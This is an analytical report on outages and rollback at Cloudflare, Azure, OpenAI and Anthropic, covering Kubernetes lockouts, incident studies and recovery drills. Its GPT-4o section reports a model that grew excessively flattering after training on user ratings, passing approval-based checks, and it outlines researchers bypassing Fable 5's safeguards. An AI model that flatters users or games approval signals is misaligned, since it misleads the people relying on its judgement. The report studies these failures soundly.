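Cloudflare has responded by moving routine changes out of the fast channel. In 2026 it announced that it had built Snapstone, which packages a configuration change and puts it through the same staged release and automatic rollback as new software. Teams could arrange this before, but each had to do much of the work itself, and many did not. Snapstone can handle any kind of configuration, including a data file like the one in November or an on-off setting like the one in December.

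It also divides some services into separate copies for different groups of customers. The system that runs customers' own programs had more than 50 releases in one week, each going to free customers first. Staff have practised using their wider emergency access.

Cloudflare says that this work would have avoided both outages. The claim is plausible for November, because a server that cannot read a new file now keeps its last known good one, and staging would have stopped the release early. In December, only staging or a correction to the old code would have helped. The setting that turned off the test tool was valid, so servers would not have rejected it and gone back to an older one.

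Staging and last known good settings can also fail together, as they did at Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs web traffic to customers' sites. According to InfoQ (2025), a faulty configuration took it down for nearly nine hours on 29 October 2025, along with the Azure portal that customers use to manage their systems. Microsoft explains that the configuration caused damage only after a delay, so it passed the health check at every stage. The system then saved it as the new last known good copy. An operator can reduce this risk by waiting longer between stages and keeping several older copies, but a longer wait also delays every repair that goes through the same system.

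Cloudflare stages its internal changes only "in most cases", and it does not list the exceptions or explain how it handles emergency kill switches. If Snapstone stages kill switch commands too, a network-wide outage will last longer. If those commands are exempt, staff could again send an untested command to every server within seconds, this time while under pressure. A company could let staff choose each time, reserving instant release for emergencies, but they would need to judge quickly how much of the network was already failing.

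On 9 October, three weeks before the outage later that month, the protection system at Azure Front Door blocked an incompatible configuration. Microsoft's engineers made the bad choice to override the block manually, and the configuration disrupted service, mainly in Europe and Africa.

Microsoft has since added a check that might suit emergency commands better than a staged release. Each Front Door server now runs a separate process, which Microsoft calls the "Food Taster", that tests every configuration change before the live software receives it. If the change crashes this process, customers' traffic is unaffected. All servers could run the check at the same time, so it need not add the minutes that a staged release does. The check would have caught Cloudflare's December bug only if the process had also handled a request that used the test rules. It could still miss a fault that appears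 after a delay, as the 29 October fault did.

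## AI developers' own incidents: the OpenAI lockout of 2024 and the rollback of models

On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's engineers found the cause of an outage three minutes after the first alert. ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the API through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models still took about four hours to recover fully, because the engineers could remove the program responsible only through the system it had overloaded.

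### A monitoring service that blocked its own removal

OpenAI runs its products on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of machines managed by Kubernetes. This widely used program assigns software to machines and restarts whatever crashes. Engineers send instructions for a cluster to its API server, the central part of the control plane. The cluster's machines, called nodes, also query the API server to find out what is running where.

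According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the company released a new telemetry service to monitor its clusters better by collecting measurements from their control planes. The service's configuration made every node send resource-intensive requests to the API server, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. OpenAI does not describe the requests, but Mauskop (2024) suggests a likely form in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, an article for the hosting company Render. Monitoring programs often request a list of the software on their own node. Kubernetes does not index its records by node, so the API server may have to read the records of the whole cluster and discard nearly all of them.

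The total load then grows with the square of the number of nodes. Suppose a test cluster has 50 nodes and a production cluster has 5,000. The production cluster sends 100 times as many requests, and each request takes 100 times as much work, so the API servers have 10,000 times as much work. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and seen no trouble. It had also checked how much memory and processor time the service would use, but not how much load it would put on the API servers.

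DNS caching then delayed the visible effects of the damage. Programs in a cluster use DNS to find one another, and at OpenAI DNS needed the control plane. But each node kept copies of recent answers, which expired over about 20 minutes, so a cluster's services kept running for a while after its control plane had failed. OpenAI's release process mainly monitored the health of services and did too little to monitor the health of clusters, so OpenAI kept installing the telemetry service in more clusters.

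| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:23 pm | An engineer merges the change and automatic deployment begins |
| 2:51 pm | The change reaches the first clusters |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts reach the engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Engineers identify the cause, and users see the first errors |
| 3:20 pm | The change reaches the last clusters |
| 3:27 pm | Engineers begin moving traffic away from damaged clusters |
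| 3:40 pm | The outage is at its worst |
| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
| 5:36 to 5:45 pm | Most API and ChatGPT traffic recovers |
| 7:38 pm | The last clusters recover |

The alerts came 22 minutes after the change reached the first clusters, about as long as the cached DNS answers lasted. As those answers expired, nodes requested new ones from the DNS servers, and these requests added to the load on the control planes. The deployment finished four minutes after engineers identified the cause.

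A Kubernetes engineer who blogs at ahmet.im finds the speed of the release worrying. The engineer's team updates production clusters in batches, one region at a time, and waits 30 to 60 minutes between batches. Even a 30-minute wait would have outlasted OpenAI's cached DNS records, so the first batch would have failed visibly before the next one started.

### Regaining control of the clusters

OpenAI has tools that detect and reverse bad deployments, and the detection worked. But removing the telemetry service meant sending an instruction to the API servers, which were too busy to accept it. The rollback therefore depended on the control plane, one of the systems it was meant to repair.

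The engineers tried three workarounds at the same time. They shrank the clusters so fewer nodes sent requests. They blocked network access to the administrative interface to keep out new resource-intensive requests while the API servers caught up. They also gave the API servers more computing resources so they could work through the queue and still accept an instruction. Together, these measures restored enough control to delete the service, though OpenAI does not report how much each one contributed.

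The first cluster recovered 80 minutes after the engineers had identified the cause. As clusters came back, many services tried to download what they needed at once and hit resource limits, a problem similar to the one at Google Cloud in 2025. Engineers had to help some of them by hand. The last clusters recovered four hours and 22 minutes after the diagnosis. The outage is an unusually clear case of a circular dependency because the lost access delayed only the repair, while at Rogers and Facebook it also slowed the search for the cause.

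A control plane failure need not affect users, because the data plane can keep running without it. Mauskop points out that Kubernetes DNS servers can answer queries from memory and need the API server only when they start. In January 2022, Render rebooted the control plane machines of a cluster in Frankfurt during an incident. The cluster's DNS servers ran on those machines and could not restart, so customers' programs began to fail as well. Render then moved the DNS servers to data plane machines. When another telemetry service overwhelmed several of Render's control planes at once in May 2024, customers' programs kept running.

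Mauskop suspects that OpenAI had made the same mistake, since a common installation tool puts DNS servers on control plane machines by default. Another guess, on ahmet.im, is that OpenAI used a DNS server of its own design. OpenAI has confirmed neither explanation.

Neither change to DNS would have let the engineers back in. To regain access, the engineer at ahmet.im relies partly on a Kubernetes feature that puts an administrator's requests ahead of those from automated programs. It is unclear whether this would have been enough at OpenAI, because an administrator's request still has to reach a working server.

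### Five promises and another long repair

OpenAI admitted that it had no way to guarantee access to an overloaded API server and promised to build emergency ("break-glass") access that would work "in any circumstances". It also promised to release all infrastructure configuration changes in stages, with checks on clusters as well as services. It would test how long the data plane could run without the control plane, and deliberately release bad changes to see whether its systems detected them. It would also remove the dependence on Kubernetes DNS, make clusters restart faster, and regularly practise replacing a whole cluster.

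OpenAI had another outage six months later, on 9 June 2025. At 11:36 pm Pacific time, a scheduled daily operating system update restarted the network software on many of the servers that run its models. That software conflicted with another program, which deleted all the servers' network routes and cut them off. OpenAI says recovery took longer partly because of the "absence of break-glass tooling", meaning emergency tools, for restoring the servers' connections.

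Without such a tool, engineers had to re-image the servers, replacing everything on each server's disk with a clean copy. They began at 2:00 am and released software to automate the remaining restarts at 6:49 am. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed. Most capacity was back by 8:00 am, but the last systems recovered at 3:00 pm, more than 15 hours after the update.

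After an outage in December 2024, OpenAI promised to keep access to its Kubernetes API servers. The June 2025 outage did not quite break that promise, because the missing tool, one for reaching individual machines without a network, belonged to a neighbouring part of the recovery path. An audit of everything needed for a repair might have found both gaps. After the second outage, OpenAI started an audit of its server configurations and turned off the automatic daily updates, which had changed servers at times no engineer had chosen.

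OpenAI has a weaker record on its promise of staged releases. According to its *Increased errors in the API* (2025), a faulty routing rule sent much of the API's main traffic to the wrong service on 24 June. Engineers removed the rule after 13 minutes, and the company then promised staged releases for network configuration, which its December 2024 promise should already have covered. In June 2025 OpenAI was also still "planning" regular disaster recovery drills, although these may have been broader than the cluster exercises it had announced before.

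Ordinary rollbacks worked in other incidents. On 9 July 2025, engineers released a faulty change to a control plane cluster that was meant for low-priority work but also managed some customer-facing servers. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) reports that the disruption lasted about 20 minutes for one model and 35 minutes for search. On 14 July 2026, a routing change overloaded part of the capacity behind ChatGPT's website, and OpenAI (2026) reversed it in about 40 minutes. Neither incident tested the promised break-glass access, because the engineers could still use their normal tools.

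In another outage that month, a configuration update disrupted logins and other functions across ChatGPT, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. OpenAI restored service with a rollback, but a separate bug in the deployment system then led to a second period of errors. As with Azure AD in 2020, the engineers were relying on a deployment system with a hidden defect.

### GPT-4o: a fast fix and a slow one

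A model update can do harm while every server and tool keeps working. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering in April 2025, engineers could still sign in and deploy, so the delay came from noticing the fault and replacing the model.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days before they judged the model's behaviour unacceptable, changed the prompt on Sunday night and began the day-long rollback on Monday. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a post of Tuesday 29 April in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that all free users had the earlier version again and that paying users should get it later that day. Users therefore had the full update for about four days, the last two with a prompt that reduced the harm.

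The system prompt was part of the problem. Willison compared OpenAI's prompts from before and after the first fix, using copies that an outsider had extracted from the model. The prompt that launched with the update included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that this prompt had unintended effects on the model's behaviour.

Models are trained with rewards for good answers, and OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited the flattery. Changing the prompt could reduce a tendency like this, but removing it required restoring the earlier weights.

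The checks before release had a common cause of failure with the training, because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users and compared measures that included these ratings. A model that has learned to earn approval will tend to do well on such a test, so the staged release could not give much warning. Some expert testers had felt that the model was "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

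Rolling back the weights also leaves other parts of the system unchanged. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next, sometimes made the flattery worse. Anything the faulty version stored there presumably remained after the rollback, though OpenAI does not discuss this.

### Fable 5: turning off a model in every cloud

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw a model that it considered sound. It had released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. The same day it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order. Bloomberg's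 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same and that the finding did not justify recalling a product.

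According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone.

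Anthropic could disable the models in its own products, but other companies also sold access to them. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in every version of Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also offered Fable 5, so Anthropic needed action in at least three outside clouds. Older Claude models stayed available throughout, so most customers had an alternative.

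It is unclear how quickly access ended. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) repeats a claim from an unnamed source that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model. A copy of Anthropic's status notice in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates from 8:50 pm Eastern time, about three and a half hours after the letter arrived. AWS posted its notice at 9:26 pm. Companies may announce a shutdown before or after carrying it out, so these times are only a rough guide to when access ended.

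Restoring the models took much longer. Anthropic worked with the government on the Amazon report and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

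Anthropic promised to restore access through other clouds as quickly as possible. GitHub announced that Fable 5 was back in Copilot on 1 July, according to a copy of the announcement in traeai (2026). An engineer tested the model on AWS that day for Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Five AWS regions listed the model as active, up from two on 10 June, but one of the original two was missing. Requests through a US route worked, but requests through a worldwide route failed with server errors from one region and an error about data retention settings from another. The engineer could not find the causes, so some of these faults may have been unrelated to the suspension.

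The episode shows that a developer can turn off a model in several clouds within hours when its systems are working and its partners cooperate. It is weaker evidence about an emergency in which the developer's network or logins have failed, because somebody at Anthropic still had to reach the right people at AWS and GitHub and convince them the request was genuine.

### What a model rollback needs

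The stored copy of the old weights has to run on the operator's current serving software. OpenAI had released several updates to GPT-4o since May 2024 and could go back to a recent one. Customers also need the old version to stay available. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* rules out retiring the model before 9 June 2027, a year after its launch. That date helps customers plan for an ordinary retirement, but the government's order made the model unavailable after three days.

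How long it takes to reload the processors depends on how many are spare. An operator can load the old model onto the spare ones, move some users across, and reuse the processors this frees for the next group. If the spare processors amount to a share s of those in use, and loading and checking one group takes t hours, the whole rollback takes about

t / s

hours. With 10% spare and two hours for each group, that is 20 hours. With 25% spare it is eight. These figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own, but they show how a rollback can take a day even when nothing goes wrong. An operator in a hurry can take processors out of use without a replacement, and some users then get errors or slower answers.

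Spare processors are scarce. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic called computing power a constraint "across the entire industry". Operators also need this spare capacity for other kinds of failure. When a network fault disrupted two of Anthropic's models in March 2026, engineers ended the disruption by moving the work to healthy equipment, according to the company's account, reproduced by Pingoru (2026). During OpenAI's outage of June 2025, too little healthy equipment was left to do this fully. A company that had to roll back a model during such an outage would already have used up the spare processors it needed.

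A prompt that suits one version of a model may have a different effect on another, so an operator that restores only the weights may create a combination nobody has tested. The safest course is to store each model with the prompt and settings it ran with, and restore them together. OpenAI's repair in April 2025 went through at least one mixed stage, in which the new weights ran under a corrected prompt.

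Developers also need to know which part of a system is at fault before they roll it back. Three unrelated changes led to the complaints about Anthropic's coding assistant in spring 2026. Two were the lower reasoning effort and the instruction to keep replies short, and the third, according to ice-ice-bear's *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026), was a caching bug. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each affected different users at different times. All three were in the product built around the model, so restoring an earlier model would have used a great deal of computing power without fixing them.

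Safety classifiers add a harder constraint, because rolling one back can bring back a known vulnerability. Anthropic could easily restore Fable 5's June classifier, but that would reopen the bypass that led to the government's order. Joyner and colleagues describe the same conflict for software whose earlier version has a known security hole. A company whose new classifier blocks too much may therefore have to fix it without reverting to the old one.

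Classifiers can also make one model depend on another. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to the older Opus 4.8. If a fault forced Anthropic to withdraw Opus 4.8, it would have to send those requests to another model or refuse them. GitHub notes that Fable 5, unlike the other Claude models in Copilot, requires Anthropic to retain data so that its classifiers can work. A customer who switches models in an emergency may therefore have to ask a senior colleague to approve a change to a privacy setting.

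### When the fault belongs to a supplier

AI developers also depend on companies whose systems they cannot repair. During Cloudflare's outage of November 2025, some people could not open ChatGPT in a browser, but the mobile apps, the API and OpenAI's own servers kept working, according to OpenAI's status record as cited by BTW Media. The errors affected OpenAI's websites between about 3:30 and 6:40 am Pacific time, and recovery began once Cloudflare had rolled back its change.

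One of those websites was platform.openai.com, where software developers manage their use of the API. Some developers could not open it, although their programs could still use the models. A developer who needed to cancel a stolen access key that morning might have had to wait for Cloudflare to recover.

OpenAI (2026) reports a different fault on 23 July 2026, when failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider cut off traffic to and from one region. Service had begun to recover by 11:16 am Pacific time, but the provider's automatic protection against attacks then disrupted the network again, and full recovery came only at about 2:26 pm. OpenAI's engineers could not roll back the provider's maintenance or switch off its protection themselves. In such a case they can only send traffic to another region, which again requires spare capacity.

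### Repairing a model with the model's help

Programmers increasingly use AI models to write code and read error logs, and engineers at AI developers have good reason to use their own company's models. They could then come to depend on a model to repair the service that runs it. OpenAI's accounts of its December 2024 and June 2025 outages do not mention engineers losing an AI tool, so this danger is an inference from how these services are built.

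The public versions of these tools have failed together with the rest of the service. OpenAI reports that in spring 2026 an overloaded login component caused errors in ChatGPT and in signing in to the Codex app. ilert's *Regional identity failure disrupts ChatGPT and Codex* describes a July 2026 outage in which the loss of one copy of an identity database affected both ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's staff may use a separate internal copy of Codex, but unless it has its own logins and processors, the same fault could take it down.

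At first, losing the assistant only slows a repair, because the engineers can still read the logs themselves. The repair depends on the assistant once nobody on duty knows the system well enough to work without it. This dependency can develop gradually, and it will not appear on a list of servers and logins. Losing the assistant would also affect diagnosis, which took most of the repair time at Rogers and in most of Cloudflare's outages.

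An assistant that is faulty but still running could do more damage than one that is down. If an engineer suspects the wrong router during an outage and asks a model as sycophantic as GPT-4o was in April 2025 for a second opinion, it may well agree with her. OpenAI's staff took about two days after the full release to recognise that the fault was serious, and an engineer in the middle of an outage would have less time to notice it.

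An employee can also lose access to a model for legal reasons. The June 2026 order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a foreign engineer using Fable 5 to fix a fault that evening would have had to stop.

The simplest precaution is to keep a different model available. On 16 July 2026 an upstream fault caused errors in Fable 5 for Copilot users, with up to 31% of requests failing, and GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) notes that users could avoid the errors by choosing another model. An AI developer's substitute should come from a competitor or run on the engineers' own machines, since the developer's own older models may depend on the same failed login or network. A company may be reluctant to send internal logs and code to a competitor's model. A smaller open model on a laptop avoids that problem but will be less capable, and the engineers would need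 to have tried it on real faults beforehand.

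## What studies of many incidents show about rollback

To estimate how often recovery paths fail, researchers need a large set of incidents sorted consistently by cause and repair. Accounts of single outages, like those at Rogers, Cloudflare and OpenAI, are not enough. Most detailed studies of this kind come from Microsoft, where researchers can read the company's internal incident records.

### Three studies at Microsoft

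*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) studied 152 high-severity incidents in Microsoft Teams, a meeting and messaging service. The sample excludes about 35% of incidents because they lacked a complete post-mortem, the review that engineers write afterwards. Rollback ended 22.4% of the incidents in the sample, more than any other type of repair. Satarin (2023) lists all the paper's categories and figures in slides of the same title.

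*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents in Microsoft's AI services, including the one that sells OpenAI's models, from June 2020 to February 2024. Two of the researchers independently read and labelled the high-severity incidents. Their labels for the type of repair agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.893, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They labelled the incidents in several rounds and kept the round with the best agreement, so this figure somewhat overstates their agreement. Company policy did not allow them to publish the number of incidents.

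Rollback ended 15.2% of these incidents. Engineers restored earlier software in 8.9% of cases and earlier configuration in 6.3%. Another 7.6% ended when engineers added or disabled a feature. Kill switches would belong in that group, but Chen and colleagues do not separate them from added features.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. Five engineers divided the incidents among themselves, and a second labelling of 31 of them gave a kappa of 0.89. The paper's list of repairs has no entry for rollback, but its "hotfix" entry, a manual change to code or configuration, may include some cases where engineers reversed an earlier change.

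| How the incident ended | Teams | Generative AI services, 2020–2024 | Model serving, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% | 15.2% | No category |
| Fix to code | 7.9% | 7.6% | 28.2%, with configuration |
| Fix to configuration | 13.2% | 13.0% | Counted with code |
| More capacity, restarts or moved traffic | 21.1% | 12.1% | 23.1% |
| Improvised steps | 11.8% | 22.4% | No category |
| Repair by a customer or another company | 15.8% | 10.0% | No category |
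| Recovered without a repair | 7.9% | 19.7% | 48.1% |
| Deleted deployment | No category | No category | 0.6% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because each team drew up its own categories. Rollback's smaller share in the AI services could mean that fewer of their faults came from recent changes. Chen and colleagues found that ageing hardware and other infrastructure problems caused 27.2% of incidents and customers' own mistakes caused 14.1%, and rollback would fix neither problem.

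### How many incidents come from changes

None of the three teams counted the incidents caused by a change. They sorted causes by type, such as a bug in the code. A bug may exist for years before anything triggers it, like the one that Cloudflare's kill switch exposed in December 2025. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's figure that changes cause roughly 70% of outages in its live systems.

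In the Teams study, the closest equivalents are code bugs, configuration bugs and deployment errors, which together account for 52.7% of incidents. Rollback ended at most 43% of these, assuming every rollback in the study fell within this group. The categories do not show whether engineers tried a rollback before ending the others in some other way. Rollback did best on configuration bugs, ending 47% of those incidents, while a corrected configuration ended 21%.

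### How long recovery took

The AI services were slower to recover than Microsoft's other cloud services for every type of repair. Recovery took an average of 1.12 units of time for AI incidents and 0.65 for the others, in a scale Chen and colleagues used to disguise the real times while keeping their ratio. They attribute the slower recovery partly to immature monitoring, since people rather than automatic alarms reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others.

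Ranganathan and colleagues report that a quarter of incidents in April 2025 took longer than about 32 hours to end, and a quarter in May took longer than about 49 hours. These times are far longer than the outages at Google Cloud or OpenAI, but 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address through which customers reach a particular model. The researchers attribute the long times mainly to manual work, especially hotfixes, which engineers have to validate before release.

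Ghosh and colleagues found that engineers took significantly longer to fix code or configuration by hand than to roll a change back. Part of rollback's advantage comes from how the researchers sorted the incidents. A study that sorts this way would count the 2020 Azure AD outage as a fix by hand and include the time engineers lost to the failed rollback. Failed rollbacks therefore make manual repair look slower and never count against rollback.

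### No category for a broken recovery path

None of the three studies has a category for repair tools that were down, engineers who could not log in, or circular dependencies. The Teams study comes closest, because Ghosh and colleagues also recorded what delayed each repair.

| What delayed the repair in the Teams study | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.6% |
| Unclear | 27.6% |
| Poor documents or procedures | 10.5% |
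| Slow deployment | 10.5% |
| Manual work | 9.2% |
| A cause that was hard to find | 7.2% |
| Dependence on another team or company | 7.2% |

In about 30% of incidents, poor instructions, slow deployment or manual steps delayed the repair even after engineers knew the cause. An engineer locked out of the deployment console could be counted under slow deployment, manual work, dependence on others or "unclear". The share of incidents that involved a broken recovery path could therefore be anywhere from zero to 65%, which is the total for those four categories and the one for documents. It is probably near the bottom of that range, because badly written instructions and slow releases are common problems, but the data don't allow a narrower estimate.

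Ranganathan and colleagues also asked what had delayed each repair, but they give no breakdown of the answers.

Failed rollbacks also go unrecorded when researchers assign only one type of repair to each incident. Ranganathan and colleagues recorded the first action that worked, while Chen and colleagues chose the category most prominent in the engineers' notes. Under either rule, the Azure AD outage would probably count as a configuration fix. OpenAI's December 2024 outage would probably count as an infrastructure fix, because engineers had to relieve the overloaded clusters before they could delete the faulty service.

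According to Surfing Complexity's *dear researchers* (2026), engineers responding to an incident roll back any change whose timing fits the problem, on much weaker evidence than they would accept when looking for a bug. Some of those changes must be unrelated to the incident, so rolling them back succeeds but does not help. To be useful, a count of every rollback attempt would have to separate these cases from those where engineers could not carry out the rollback at all.

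One study outside Microsoft, *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024), has a category that partly covers this kind of failure: "Hindering Remediation", for automation that got in the way of a repair. Nash searched the VOID, a public collection of more than 10,000 incident reports that she runs, for words such as "automated" and "load balancer". She found 459 reports and narrowed these to 189 for close reading. Azure AD's broken rollback would fit the category, and so would the automatic protection that disrupted a provider's network again while OpenAI was recovering in July 2026.

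Nash reports that people had to step in to resolve 75% of the incidents, but her slides give no count for the hindering label. Such a count would cover only incidents involving automation, so it would leave out cases where engineers were locked out and automation played no part.

### Which incidents reach the studies

High-severity records, like published reports, leave out many quick rollbacks, and this can distort the apparent rate of broken rollbacks. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 faulty changes and 2% of them break the rollback, the rate assumed earlier in the worked example of a backup path. Engineers reverse the other 980, and only 80 of those do enough damage first to count as high-severity incidents. All 20 changes that broke the rollback also count as high-severity. A researcher reading the high-severity records would therefore find a broken rollback in 20 of 100 incidents, ten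 times the true rate among faulty changes. If the researcher recorded only the repair that worked in each incident, the study would miss all 20 broken rollbacks.

Studies that select incidents by severity can also leave out the worst outages. Microsoft grades incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4. Ranganathan and colleagues studied only grade 2 incidents and those with an internal grade of 2.5, which are as serious as grade 2 but were resolved by engineers in business hours. Their sample therefore contains nothing like Facebook's six hours offline. The Teams sample includes one grade 0 incident, and about 30% of its incidents are grade 1.

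Other samples leave out incidents by cause. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu et al., 2019) covers 112 serious incidents on Microsoft's Azure cloud between March and September 2018, all due to software bugs. These made up about 40% of the serious incidents in that period. The missing post-mortems in the Teams study could bias its results in either direction, because engineers may skip the review after an easy repair or be too exhausted to finish it after a hard one.

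All these studies also come from one company, Microsoft. It had invested in automatic rollback and drills after the Azure AD outage, so its record may not be typical of a younger AI developer.

Studies of public status pages cover more companies but give less detail about each repair. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, measured how eight AI services from OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI failed and recovered. Their data came from the providers' own reports, according to atlarge-research's *llm-service-analysis*, the code they published with the paper.

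Those reports can be very short. OpenAI's *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025) consists of a notice that staff were investigating and another, on 8 July, that all affected services had recovered. Readers can't tell from it whether a change caused the errors or how engineers ended them.

*AIDA* (2026) describes a registry of disruptions at 30 AI providers from January 2025 to October 2026. The registry lists 1,529 incidents at Anthropic and 1,299 at OpenAI, but only 67 at the AI services of Azure and Amazon combined. Azure and Amazon sell many of the same models, so the gap probably reflects how readily each company posts notices as much as how often its service fails.

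### What it would take to measure the rate

Even a study that looked for broken recovery paths could miss them in a sample of ordinary size. If the true rate were 2% and a faulty change had caused every incident, a set of 152 incidents would contain about three cases, with about a 5% chance of containing none (0.98¹⁵²). Breaking the cases down by type of failure, such as a login service or a shared network, would require thousands of incidents.

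Chen and colleagues gathered hundreds of thousands of AI-related incidents from Microsoft's database, which includes the engineers' discussions, before choosing the ones they read closely. Reading that many by hand is impractical, but researchers have begun to use language models to read incident reports. Aldea (2025), in *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*, used GPT-4.1 Mini to extract the main facts from 348 reports in the VOID. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (2026) applies the same idea to cloud providers' reports. A model could easily search such records for failed logins as well, though it would find only those that engineers had written down.

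Interviews can recover some of what incident reports omit. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020) studied 30 incidents, half through interviews with engineers and half from public reports. An engineer asked what she tried first may mention a console that would not load, even if her written report began with the step that worked.

The repairs an operator makes after an incident are another source of evidence. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) analyses 1,302 tasks and 2,203 code reviews from 2015 to 2025 at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. Follow-up tasks that add emergency logins or remove a dependency from a repair script would suggest that the recovery path failed during the incident.

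Records of changes would give a better rate than records of incidents, because they include the changes that went well. Kapel and colleagues obtained such records from ING, a Dutch bank. Its engineers closed about 175,000 changes between November 2022 and October 2023, and about 2.4% of them, some 4,000, caused an incident in the bank's two most urgent classes. That share may be too low, because it counts only changes that staff named as the cause in the incident record. Earlier research at the bank, *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes*, found that poor data made it hard to link incidents to the changes that caused them.

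ING's rules already require most of the records a researcher would need. If a change does not work, engineers are supposed to carry out its rollback or repair plan, and they close every change with a code for success, success with problems, failure or cancellation. Adding a code for rollbacks that engineers attempted but could not carry out would identify broken recovery paths even when no serious incident followed. If 2% of the 4,000 harmful changes broke the rollback, the bank would record about 80 cases in a year. An AI developer that logs its changes the same way could do this too, but one with far fewer changes would need several years to collect as many.

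## Tests and drills of recovery paths

A bank that logs its failed rollbacks learns that a recovery path is broken only after somebody has needed it. Operators can find broken paths sooner by deliberately causing a failure, under supervision, and then trying the repair. GitHub, Google, Cloudflare and Meta (called Facebook until October 2021) have described doing this, and some of their tests went badly.

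### Cutting one script off from github.com

GitHub's database servers have to keep serving customers during a deployment, so its tool blocks network traffic only from the deployment script. GitHub runs the script in its own Linux control group, a set of processes that the operating system limits as a unit. It inspects the traffic leaving that group with eBPF, a Linux feature that lets engineers attach small programs to the core of the operating system.

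The inspection program can check only numeric addresses, and GitHub's systems change too often to keep a list of their addresses up to date. A second program therefore redirects the group's DNS lookups to a filter, which checks each name against a block list. When the script looks up github.com, the filter blocks the lookup.

When the filter refuses a DNS lookup, it logs the refused name and the full command behind it, such as a file download, so the team can fix the problem without guessing which command caused it. The filter can identify the command because every lookup carries a number, and the inspection program records which process sent it. GitHub also gets a list of every domain that a deployment contacted. The tool went live after a six-month rollout, but GitHub has not published how many dependencies it caught.

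The filter blocks only the domain names that somebody thought to list. It also checks only the script's own lookups, so it would probably miss a transient dependency, which looks like an ordinary call to another internal service. A reviewer reading the list of contacted domains might ask what that service does, but would have to know to ask.

### Recovering with everything else switched off

BellJar, a test system that Meta (2022) described seven months after the Facebook outage, gives engineers virtual machines and blocks all their network traffic, including traffic between programs on the same machine. Little works except the basic operating system. The team responsible for a service then lists what it assumes will be healthy during a recovery, such as DNS or one named storage cluster, and BellJar allows traffic only to those.

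The test runs the team's recovery procedure on these machines, using the commands an engineer would type in a real outage, and passes if the service comes up healthy. Teams can run it on every new version, so a version that needs something extra to recover fails before release.

Meta prefers a list of allowed services because it has thousands of services and nobody can name them all. With 2,000 services, blocking them one at a time would take 2,000 tests for each recovery procedure. Those tests would miss failures in tools that can fetch a file from either of two places and fail only if both are down, and testing every pair of services would take about two million tests. A single sealed test blocks every service that is not on the list, so it covers them all, alone or in combination.

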